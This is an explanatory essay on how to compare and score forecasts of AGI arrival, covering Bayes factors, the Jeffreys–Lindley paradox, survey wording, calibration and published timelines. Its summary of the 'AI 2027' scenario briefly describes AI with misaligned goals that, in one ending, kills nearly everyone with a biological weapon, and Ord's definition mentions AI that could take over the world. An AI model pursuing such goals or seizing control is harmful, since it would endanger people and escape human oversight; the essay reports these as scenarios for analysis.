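People who judge forecasts by asking only whether they came true make a related mistake. Arrival fell inside both windows, so on that test the two models did equally well, and a third forecaster who had said "some time in the next thousand years" did just as well again. (Proper scoring rules avoid this by looking at the probability that each forecaster gave to the actual date.)

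None of this arithmetic works when the event itself is loosely defined. A forecast of "something like AGI" has more ways of coming true, just as a wide window does, but nobody can say afterwards what probability it gave to what happened, so it can't be penalised for being vague.

### Popper on bold claims

The philosopher of science Karl Popper accepted that a claim with more content is less likely to be true. "AGI in 2031" has more content than "AGI in the 2030s" because it implies the broader claim, along with much else. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he rejected the common view that the more probable of two theories is the better one. He thought science values theories with high content because they can be tested severely. If improbability counted against a forecast, the best forecast would be the one that ruled nothing out.

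However, Popper was describing which theories deserve to be tested, and a theory gains standing by surviving the tests. A bold forecast of the arrival date gets only one direct test, which may be decades away. Until then there are no test results, unless the reasoning behind the forecast also predicts something that will happen sooner. Popper's advice also doesn't help someone who has to act in the meantime. A government deciding whether to retrain its workforce needs to know how probable AGI is by 2035, so it has no use for an answer that is interesting but improbable.

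Popper also wanted to say that a refuted bold theory could still be closer to the truth than a timid one. His definition compared the theories' true and false consequences. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that this definition fails for false theories, because a false theory with more content than another has more true consequences and also more false ones.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2033, and one forecaster had predicted "2031" and another "between 2028 and 2032". Both were wrong. The precise forecast implies the true claim "not before 2030" and the false claim "in 2031", and the broad forecast implies neither claim. So by Popper's definition, neither forecast is closer to the truth. But forecasts of dates can also be compared by how many years they missed by, a measure Popper didn't have for theories in general.

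### How a vague hypothesis loses in statistics

Statisticians have known since the 1930s that Bayes' rule can be hard on vague hypotheses. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace the discovery to Harold Jeffreys, who worked out the first tests based on Bayes factors. In such a test, each hypothesis is judged by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all the values that it allows:

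p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

Here θ is the unknown quantity and p(θ | M) is its prior under hypothesis M. A hypothesis that allows a wide range of values includes many that fit the data badly, which lowers the average. The 1/50 in the example above is such an average.

In the standard example, a precise hypothesis puts θ at exactly zero, and a vague one spreads it evenly over an interval of width I around zero. A researcher takes n measurements, each with a standard deviation of σ, and finds that their average lies z standard errors from zero. The formula that Dennis Lindley published in 1957, with a correction that M. S. Bartlett made the same year, then gives

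Bayes factor for zero = (I/σ) × √n × e^(−z²/2)/√(2π).

Suppose there are 100 measurements and z is 2.5. An ordinary significance test rejects zero, because an average at least this far from zero would occur only about 1.2% of the time if zero were the true value. If the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start and I is 2σ, Bayes' rule also favours the rival, since it gives zero a probability of 26%. With the same measurements, making the rival vaguer by widening the interval to 10σ raises the probability of zero to 64%, and widening it to 100σ raises it to 95%.

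The formula also contains √n, so a larger sample has a similar effect if z stays the same. If I equals σ and the result is just significant at the 5% level, the probability of zero reaches 95% at about 106,000 measurements.

Statisticians disagree about which of these effects should be called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, reserves the name for the conflict between significance tests and Bayes' rule as the sample grows, which is what Lindley described. Lovric uses "Bartlett's anomaly" for the effect of a wide interval, which came to light only with Bartlett's correction. Others, including Villa and Walker (2015) in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox*, call the effect of width the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Only the effect of width matters for arrival dates, because a technology arrives for the first time just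 once, so the sample never grows.

Wagenmakers and Ly show that the precise hypothesis can be spread over a range of values, as long as it is more concentrated around zero than its rival. Bayesian Spectacles' *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* explains that the support for it then has an upper limit. The same is true of forecasts. Learning the day of arrival instead of the year would not raise the factor of 50/3, because each model spreads its probability evenly over the days in its window.

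A narrow hypothesis can still lose if the data fall far enough from its prediction. If the average of the 100 measurements were ten standard errors from zero instead of 2.5, the evidence against zero would be more than a billion billion to one, even with an interval of 100σ. The equivalent in forecasting is an arrival date outside the narrow window.

An extremely wide window is a poor way to express ignorance about when AGI will arrive, because it implies that AGI almost certainly won't arrive in the next few decades. By the formula, a hit for the three-year model favours it by a factor of 16.7 over a broad model covering 50 years, 167 over one covering 500 years, and 1,667 over one covering 5,000 years.

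People who favour precise forecasts should also be careful with this formula. Bartlett pointed out that an infinitely wide prior interval makes it certain that the parameter is zero, which he called a silly answer. Lovric notes that an analyst could "prove" any precise hypothesis by comparing it with a vague enough rival. *On the Jeffreys–Lindley's Paradox* (2013) likewise treats the paradox as a warning against testing point hypotheses with improper priors. A factor of 1,667 in favour of a three-year forecast is impressive only if somebody really believed the 5,000-year alternative.

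### The best case for a burden of proof

Defenders of the original argument can accept all of this and still distrust precise dates for AGI. Their best reply is that many people offer such dates, they can choose any date they like, and many of them have no evidence for their choice. It takes about 17 three-year windows to cover 50 years, and at most one can contain the arrival. If forecasters with no information are scattered across all 17, most will be wrong, and any who are right will seem skilled when they were only lucky.

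In that situation the discount of 3/50 is correct. Since there is no reason to prefer one narrow model over another, they should share the weight that a single broad model would get, so each gets about 3/50 of that weight. When the technology arrives, the narrow model whose window contains the date ends up with about the same weight as the broad model, and the other narrow models are ruled out. It shouldn't end up with more, because one of the windows was bound to contain the date. The discount therefore corrects for the free choice among windows, and it penalises a narrow model twice only when something other than free choice picked out the window.

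Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* illustrates this kind of doubt with a founder who says that their startup will be the next Google. Nearly all of the many startups before it became nothing like Google, even when their founders were sure they would. A listener should start from that record and ask what makes this founder different. The low prior here is about the person making the claim, and the argument from ignorance failed to establish such a prior about forecasters.

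How far a forecast deserves the same treatment depends on how the forecaster arrived at its date. Some forecasters calculate the date with a method that could have produced a different one, and in that case the method needs assessing. But a method can also contain hidden free choices. Suppose a model has four settings, each with two defensible values. It can produce up to 16 dates, and a modeller who publishes only the most striking one has chosen it almost as freely as someone who guessed. Running the model with all 16 combinations would show how much of the precision came from the modeller's choices.

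People can make broad forecasts without evidence at least as easily as precise ones, and saying that a technology is "decades away" carries less risk of embarrassment than naming a year. Anyone who discounts unsupported dates should also discount unsupported claims such as "not in our lifetimes".

Some sceptics point out that AI researchers made bold predictions in the past that failed. Karnofsky thinks they exaggerate this record. A historical review he summarises found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after that, and the next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about narrow commercial programs. One main episode of overconfidence about human-level AI is too little to estimate a hit rate from. It gives some reason for caution about new dates, but much less than the record of failed startups gives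 for caution about a new startup.

#### How heavy is it?

Karnofsky also considers several priors that could set the burden of proof, and they differ enormously. He gives a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in human history. If humanity's past and future together contain between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, an even prior gives each century a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. Raising that to even 15% requires a Bayes factor of about 180 to 18,000. If civilisation might last for billions of years, the factor is in the millions.

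He answers that we already know the centuries are not alike. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people have only just begun trying to build AI. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. By his own estimate, the evidence about this particular century must still justify raising that probability about a hundredfold.

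Starting from a prior about AI makes the burden of proof much lighter. Davidson's central estimates give AGI a 13% chance by 2060 and a 20% chance by 2100. Karnofsky's figures, for AI that could automate scientific and technological research, are about 50% and two thirds. Moving from Davidson's estimates to Karnofsky's requires Bayes factors of 6.7 and 8, and Karnofsky concludes that the burden is not enormous. Someone who starts from the century prior and someone who starts from Davidson's may both say that the burden of proof is on the believer in AGI, but mean amounts of evidence that differ by a factor of a thousand, so it would help if they stated the amount.

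In the debate about superintelligence, the critic eventually said that everything depends on whether current AI methods are relevant to it. The critic thought they were not, because they lack the ability to notice a missing skill and learn it efficiently, and so took recent progress as no evidence at all. This reasoning is sound, since a low prior stays low when the Bayes factor is one, but it requires the critic to be very sure about the methods. Suppose the critic allowed a 10% chance of being wrong about them, and a 20% chance of superintelligence within the decade in that case. The probability of superintelligence within the decade would then be at least 2%. To keep it below 1% with the same 20% estimate, the critic has to be more than 95% sure that current methods are irrelevant, which is a precise and confident claim about AI that needs evidence.

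## Comparing forecasts with different windows, definitions and detail

In late 2026, published forecasts of AGI range from next year to the second half of the century. Some of that spread is disagreement, and some of it comes from people answering different questions. To separate the two, a reader can put the forecasts into a common form:

1. Fix one event, in enough detail that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
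2. Turn each forecast into the probability of arrival by each of the same few dates.
3. Undo any condition, such as "if AGI arrives at all" or "if nobody slows the research down".
4. Where a forecast gives no figure for one of the dates, assume a shape for the curve and state the assumption.

The first step in comparing forecasts, establishing which event each one predicts, is often the hardest. Zvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people use "timelines" for the time until a system has some ability, until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027", without defining it. Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* what anyone could score that prediction against.

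Sometimes a reader can supply the missing definition. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what "powerful AI" could do before it assesses the AI company Anthropic's prediction of such a system by early 2027. For example, the system could automate virtually all AI research and most of the scientific research that people can do remotely. Readers can then check the prediction, provided that Anthropic meant the same thing.

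### Why a median is not enough

Most published forecasts give little more than a median. Suppose two forecasters, writing at the end of 2026, both give the end of 2040 as their median. The first spreads the probability evenly over 2036 to 2045, while the second expects a constant hazard rate of about 4.8% a year.

| Forecast | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
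| Evenly over 2036–2045 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Constant hazard rate | 18% | 36% | 50% | 70% |

Someone deciding what to do before 2030 would treat these as opposite forecasts. A second percentile would have shown the difference, since the first forecaster's probability reaches 25% in mid-2038 and the second's in late 2032.

Prediction markets sometimes have a separate market on arrival by the end of each year, and the prices together form a cumulative curve. *Forecasting AGI* reads the markets on the site Manifold this way, and finds that the probability rises quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. This shape seems reasonable, because if AGI had not arrived by then, that would suggest it is harder than expected, and there would be more time for regulation.

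### A survey with a condition in it

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

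The institute asked experts how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

It would be easy to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050", but the 50% applies only to the cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. If we treat the survey as one forecaster's view, we can undo the condition by multiplying each figure by 0.8:

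- 20% by 2039
- 40% by 2050
- 60% by 2065
- 80% by 2100

The unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2058 if the probability is spread evenly between those dates. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% chance by 2047 as well.

To estimate the chance by the end of 2030, we have to assume how the 20% is spread over the years to the end of 2039. If it is spread evenly from the time of the survey, the chance by the end of 2030 is about 7%. If the yearly probability instead starts at zero and rises in a straight line, the chance is about 2%. The survey's answers fit both figures equally well, so anyone who quotes one should mention the assumption behind it.

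Treating a panel as one forecaster is also a simplification. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance by 2050. But multiplying each panelist's own two figures gives 30%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 30%. The 40% for the real panel could be too high or too low for the same reason. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A curve built from median answers leaves out most of the disagreement, but pooling the experts' whole distributions would keep it.

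### The forecasts side by side

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. In late October 2026, its median for the first "weakly general AI" was September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The median for the "first general AI system" was November 8, 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036.

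The earliest milestone the AI Futures Project forecasts is the automated coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Brendan Halstead's model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

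The group then changed its forecasts sharply on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

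The table puts these forecasts on the same dates. Some entries are only limits, based on the fact that cumulative probability never falls. For example, a forecast that reaches 75% in 2036 must be at least 75% in 2039. The 54% and 51% are estimates based on spreading probability evenly between the published percentiles.

| Event and source | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2039 | By end of 2050 |
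|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, October) | 54% | Above 75% | Above 75% | Above 75% |
| First general AI (Metaculus, October) | Below 25% | 51% | Above 75% | Above 75% |
| Panel agrees that AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute, April–May) | 0.3–2% | 2–7% | 20% | 40% |
| Automated coder, no slowdown (Halstead, August) | At most 60% | 60–80% | At least 80% | At least 80% |
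| Top-expert-dominating AI, no slowdown (AI Futures Project, November) | 35–65% | At least 35–65% | At least 35–65% | At least 35–65% |

#### Which gaps are disagreements?

The forecast dates for the automated coder and the expert panel's AGI differ partly because these are different events. An AI company could prefer AI to its own programmers years before AI outperforms good lawyers and accountants, so someone could believe both forecasts.

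Metaculus's general AI and the panel's AGI are also different events, and neither implies the other. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, lists as its first requirement a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose the machine. It also requires general robotic abilities, which the panel's definition leaves out. But a system could pass a fixed list of tests without outperforming strong professionals in every office job, or pass them at a cost that the panel's definition rules out. The robotics requirement would tend to make Metaculus's date later, while the panel's performance and cost requirements would tend to make the panel's date later, so it is hard to say how much of the gap these differences explain.

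The definitions make the gap between the forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI and the panel's AGI harder to explain. The AI Futures Project's milestone requires more ability, since the AI must beat the top experts and not just a 90th-percentile professional. Yet the group gives it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel gives its easier standard a 20% chance by the end of 2039.

Most of the gap between the two forecasts is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Delays could explain part of it, since a new system might be too expensive at first, its developer might not sell it, or the panel might take a while to agree that it qualifies. But these delays would usually have to last more than a decade to reconcile the forecasts. The survey was also six months older, but the gap was already large in January, when Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were both at least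 15 years earlier than the panel's.

Even two forecasts of the same event can seem further apart than they are when one gives a mean and the other a median. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has shown an expected (mean) date in 2036, compared with Metaculus's median of 2030. A long tail of late dates pushes the mean well past the median.

#### When the forecast was made

Forecasts also go out of date. The median forecast on Metaculus for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033 in late October 2025, September 2032 in March 2026 (according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki), and November 2030 in late October 2026. The 75th percentile moved much further over that year, from June 2045 to October 2036, so the forecast became narrower as well as earlier.

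The weaker question's 25% point was September 23, 2026, about a month before the date of the copy, so more than a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have left old predictions in place, and others may think that a qualifying system already exists but nobody has confirmed it. If we were certain that none existed, we would have to remove that probability and rescale the rest, which would move the median from September 2027 to about November 2028.

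#### Undoing "no slowdown"

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before August, its authors had not been clear about this and had not all been making the same assumptions. To use these forecasts to predict what will actually happen, a reader has to factor in the probability of a slowdown.

Suppose top-expert-dominating AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if there is no slowdown, and a 10% chance if there is a substantial one. If the chance of a substantial slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

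The same condition can make forecasts that agree appear to disagree. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and presents this as a departure from the AI Futures Project. But if the group's figure were 60% assuming no slowdown, and there were a 20% chance of a slowdown that ruled out arrival in 2027, the overall probability would be 48%. Zvi could then agree with the group, unless Zvi's figure also assumes no slowdown.

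### Stricter milestones

If event A can't happen without event B, A can't come before B, and A can't be more likely than B to have happened by any given date. A system that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also beats them at AI research. So it is inconsistent to give top-expert-dominating AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 and the superhuman AI researcher only 50%.

The rule can also fill in a missing forecast. In the November update, Halstead and his coauthors all think that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can almost certainly do their coding, so the forecasters should also give the automated coder more than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In August, Halstead gave it a 60% chance by January 2030, so we can tell that his forecast has become earlier, or at least more concentrated in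 the next year, without a new figure from him.

The rule applies to probabilities by the same date, and combining medians instead can mislead. A third Metaculus question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear. The median is 28.1 months, and the middle half of the probability runs from 8 to 117 months. Adding 28 months to the median for weakly general AI, September 2027, would seem to put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system.

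Part of the explanation is that, as with the two-stage technology earlier, the median of a total can be later than the sum of the medians. The two questions also have different forecasters, about 360 for the gap and 1,900 for general AI. Some forecasters may also think that a superintelligent system could still lack the robotic abilities that general AI requires. In that case the events are not strictly nested, although their names suggest that they are.

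### Added detail

Adding detail can also make a forecast stricter. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either event. "AGI arrives in 2027 after China steals an American company's model" therefore can't be more probable than "AGI arrives in 2027". The detailed forecast often feels more probable to people because it is easier to imagine.

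The scenario *AI 2027* is full of such details. In it, AI systems come close to fully automating coding in early 2027. China steals the leading company's model, and the systems then improve themselves to superintelligence within about a year. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI. In the other, it races ahead, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

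Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027. If it does, they think there is a 30% chance that China has stolen the leading model and, if so, a 15% chance that the AI has the particular goals in the story. The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.9%, and another ten details would make it tiny. But learning that the theft never happened would give them no reason to conclude that AGI won't arrive in 2027, because the date doesn't depend on the theft.

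#### What the authors claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its scenario as a best guess, but only one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Lifland gives a fuller account in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He and his coauthors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They tried to choose the most likely option for the main points, such as the date, the government's involvement and whether the AI's goals match ours, but then had to fill in details that they considered unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because any specific goal would have been improbable. The team also wrote two endings, partly because they worried that a single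 one would make them seem more certain than they were.

It would therefore be unfair to treat the scenario as a claim that all its events will happen. But the authors did claim that 2027 was unusually likely, and readers can judge them on that claim.

Lifland also mentions a problem with always choosing the most likely next event. If each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, a writer who chooses the most likely option every month will never include anything extraordinary. Over five years, however, the chance of 60 ordinary months in a row is 0.97^60, or only 16%. The uneventful story is still the most probable single story, since any story with one extraordinary event in a particular month has a probability of about 0.5%, but it is a poor guide to what five years will be like. A scenario can therefore be more realistic overall because it includes some improbable events, even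 though they make the exact story less probable.

Detailed predictions also need a rule for partial success. Benaich grades the *State of AI Report*'s predictions each year, and according to Lee, a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. This standard is strict but consistent with the conjunction rule, under which a prediction with three independent conditions, each 80% likely, has only a 51% chance of coming true.

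### Grading a scenario by its pace

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* differently, by comparing measurable parts of the scenario with what has happened and estimating how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

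They can turn this pace into a date. A milestone that occurs in the scenario 20 months after its publication in April 2025 would take about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's speed, and arrive in July 2027. At 60%, it would take about 33 months and arrive in January 2028. The group's own estimates for the automated coder are similar, at mid-2027 for 75% and early 2028 for 60%.

This is a sensible way to use a detailed story because it gives partial credit to a prediction that comes true a few months late and provides feedback long before AGI arrives. But it doesn't measure the accuracy of a probability distribution. If two people had published the same scenario, one giving 2027 a 15% chance and the other 90%, both would have received the same grade for pace, even though the second took a much bigger risk of being wrong.

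The grade also leaves out events that can't be measured by speed. In *AI 2027*, for example, the Chinese government combines its AI projects by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues think this has not happened, and they count it as a miss in a separate, qualitative assessment.

The choice of measures also affects the grade. For the August grade, the authors dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and left out the computing power of the largest Chinese company because they had too little data. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and they wonder whether they should have chosen a better measure of it. These decisions may all be reasonable, but the authors made them after seeing some of the results.

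#### Ahead and behind at once

By November, different measures gave opposite results. In a November 5 report on Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

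Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied, and Naam finds the gap is widening.

Both could be right, since they measure different things. AI might greatly speed up research by doing short tasks quickly, while still failing at long and messy ones. The scenario assumed the two would improve together, so no single pace describes how well its forecasts are holding up. METR's estimate also warrants caution. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

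The pace grade makes *AI 2027* look five months too cautious, while a distribution shows how unlikely the same news was according to a model. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, which uses the settings of Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the speed-up happened despite that low probability.

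### How the question changes the answer

Survey forecasts depend on how the question is worded as well as on what people believe. A surveyor can fix the probability and ask for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or fix the year and ask for the chance that AGI arrives within 20 years. Both answers are points on the same cumulative probability curve, so someone with a definite curve in mind would give consistent answers. But in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, those given fixed years tended to forecast later arrival than those given fixed probabilities.

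Another change in wording had a far larger effect. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. As a group, the researchers broke the rule for nested events, though no individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two questions. Perhaps people asked about whole jobs remember obstacles that people asked about "every task" don't think of.

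Either figure can therefore mislead when quoted alone. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites 2116 as evidence that AI experts are far more conservative than the heads of AI companies. The argument would have been much weaker with 2047. A reader who has both dates should report both rather than average them, because the average would be a date that neither group gave.

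The answer options in a survey can also affect how its results should be read. In one of its surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked respondents to choose among the three. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a post on the same forum, objects that there was no option for "none of these". Respondents who expected even less progress than in the slow scenario could only choose that scenario, so the figure for slow progress is best read as "slow progress or less".

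That survey had a second problem. Respondents forecast what a panel would say about the three scenarios, but the institute reported their answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Someone who is 95% sure that progress will be slow might still expect 20% of a panel to call it rapid, and the institute would have reported that answer as a 20% chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report after the blogger titotal explained the error, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

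## How wide a forecast should be

Forecasters who agree on the event still have to decide how wide a range of dates to give. A forecast that AGI will arrive in March 2031 would be very useful if it were right, but it is probably wrong. Widening the forecast to "some time in the next 300 years" makes it probably right, but too broad to plan around.

People will accept some inaccuracy in exchange for a more useful answer. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates of the same quantity. In one, participants were told that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987, then compared two estimates of that number, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Ninety per cent preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contained the true number.

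Yaniv and Foster think that people weigh accuracy against informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance from the truth to the middle of the range, divided by the width of the range. When the true value is 159, "140 to 150" scores 14/10, or 1.4, and "50 to 300" scores 16/250, or about 0.06, so people preferred the narrow estimate only because it was more informative. The measure also penalises false precision. The midpoints of "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" are almost equally far from the truth, but the ranges score about 1.5 and 14.

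In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990), participants imagined being a senator with estimates from two aides and chose which aide to consult in future. Their choices fitted the same model. Forecasters who want to be consulted again therefore have a reason to avoid very wide ranges. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) adds that forecasters get immediate credit for being informative, but get credit for accuracy only once the answer is known. With AGI, that could take decades.

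In the 1997 experiments, Yaniv and Foster also asked 43 people to produce their own ranges for the answers to 42 general-knowledge questions, each wide enough that they were 95% sure it contained the answer. The ranges contained the answer only 43% of the time and were not significantly wider than those from a group who answered as if chatting with a friend. To reach 95%, the median participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. A range of 200 to 260 million for the US population, for example, would have had to run from below zero to 740 million.

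The problem seems worse when people know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how precise to be, and found that they often gave answers too precise for their own stated confidence, particularly on subjects they knew little about. When respondents were allowed to answer "don't know", they could avoid this conflict between precision and confidence.

A LessWrong post, *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, defends narrow guesses as a sensible compromise between accuracy and informativeness. One commenter objects that this wouldn't excuse people who understood what a 90% interval was and were paid to get it right. A narrow range is fine in a casual guess, but the objection seems correct for published forecasts, because readers will take "90%" literally.

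### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecaster's 95% ranges contain the answer about 95% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, whether or not they are right. Forecasters commonly aim to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

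Suppose that 50 out of 100 technologies arrive within ten years. Ana gives each of them a 50% chance, so she is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose between them. Ben gives 80% to each technology in one half of the list and 20% to each in the other. In the first half 40 arrive, and in the second 10 do, so he is also calibrated, and his forecasts are sharper than Ana's. Cara uses the same two halves but gives them 100% and 0%. Her forecasts are the sharpest, but 20 of them are certain and wrong.

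Calibration alone is easy to fake. Yaniv and Foster's students pointed out that someone asked for 95% ranges could be perfectly calibrated with useless answers, by giving "zero to one billion" for 95% of the questions and deliberately wrong ranges for the other 5%.

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check whether a forecaster is calibrated about its arrival. A good record on other questions is some evidence of calibration, but those questions usually resolve sooner and have better data. Forecasters therefore have to give reasons for the width they choose.

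### The case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and adopt a broad distribution that includes both. His timelines are for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord argues for a broad forecast mainly because well-informed people still disagree. Anyone with a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that experts whose forecasts fall outside it see things more clearly. Those experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

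Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are already broad. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon. Ord cites his distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to after 2050. (Kokotajlo's group has since moved its forecasts earlier.) Ord also looks at a set of published forecasts from 2023, in which the middle 80% always covered at least 50 years. His own median is 2038, with a middle 80% from 3 to 100 years away.

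The case for widening a forecast because experts disagree is strongest for an outsider who has no good way to tell which of them are right. It is weaker for someone who has studied the other experts' reasons and found mistakes in them. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of the event, and that part is no reason to widen a forecast that uses a single definition.

One reader made a similar complaint about Ord's own choice of event. The essay's examples of a transformed world include AI that could take over, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. These might arrive years apart. Ord agreed but knew of no sharper definition that served the same purpose. "AI that can do 99% of remote jobs" is easier to check, but its date could depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for people.

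#### What to do with a broad forecast

Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Ord warns against planning only for the next term just because it is the most likely. He also warns politicians against choosing whichever date in the range suits them. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, a mayor can't ignore it just because experts think it probably won't erupt.

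Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take years to have an effect. For example, he estimates that a book needs about five years, and gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain not to arrive first.

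The strongest reply accepts the broad distribution but recommends that most people focus on early arrival. Its author gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The author argues that work aimed at early arrival has more influence because fewer people are doing it, the world will have changed less by then, and early arrival is more dangerous. The author also argues that such work usually stays useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early.

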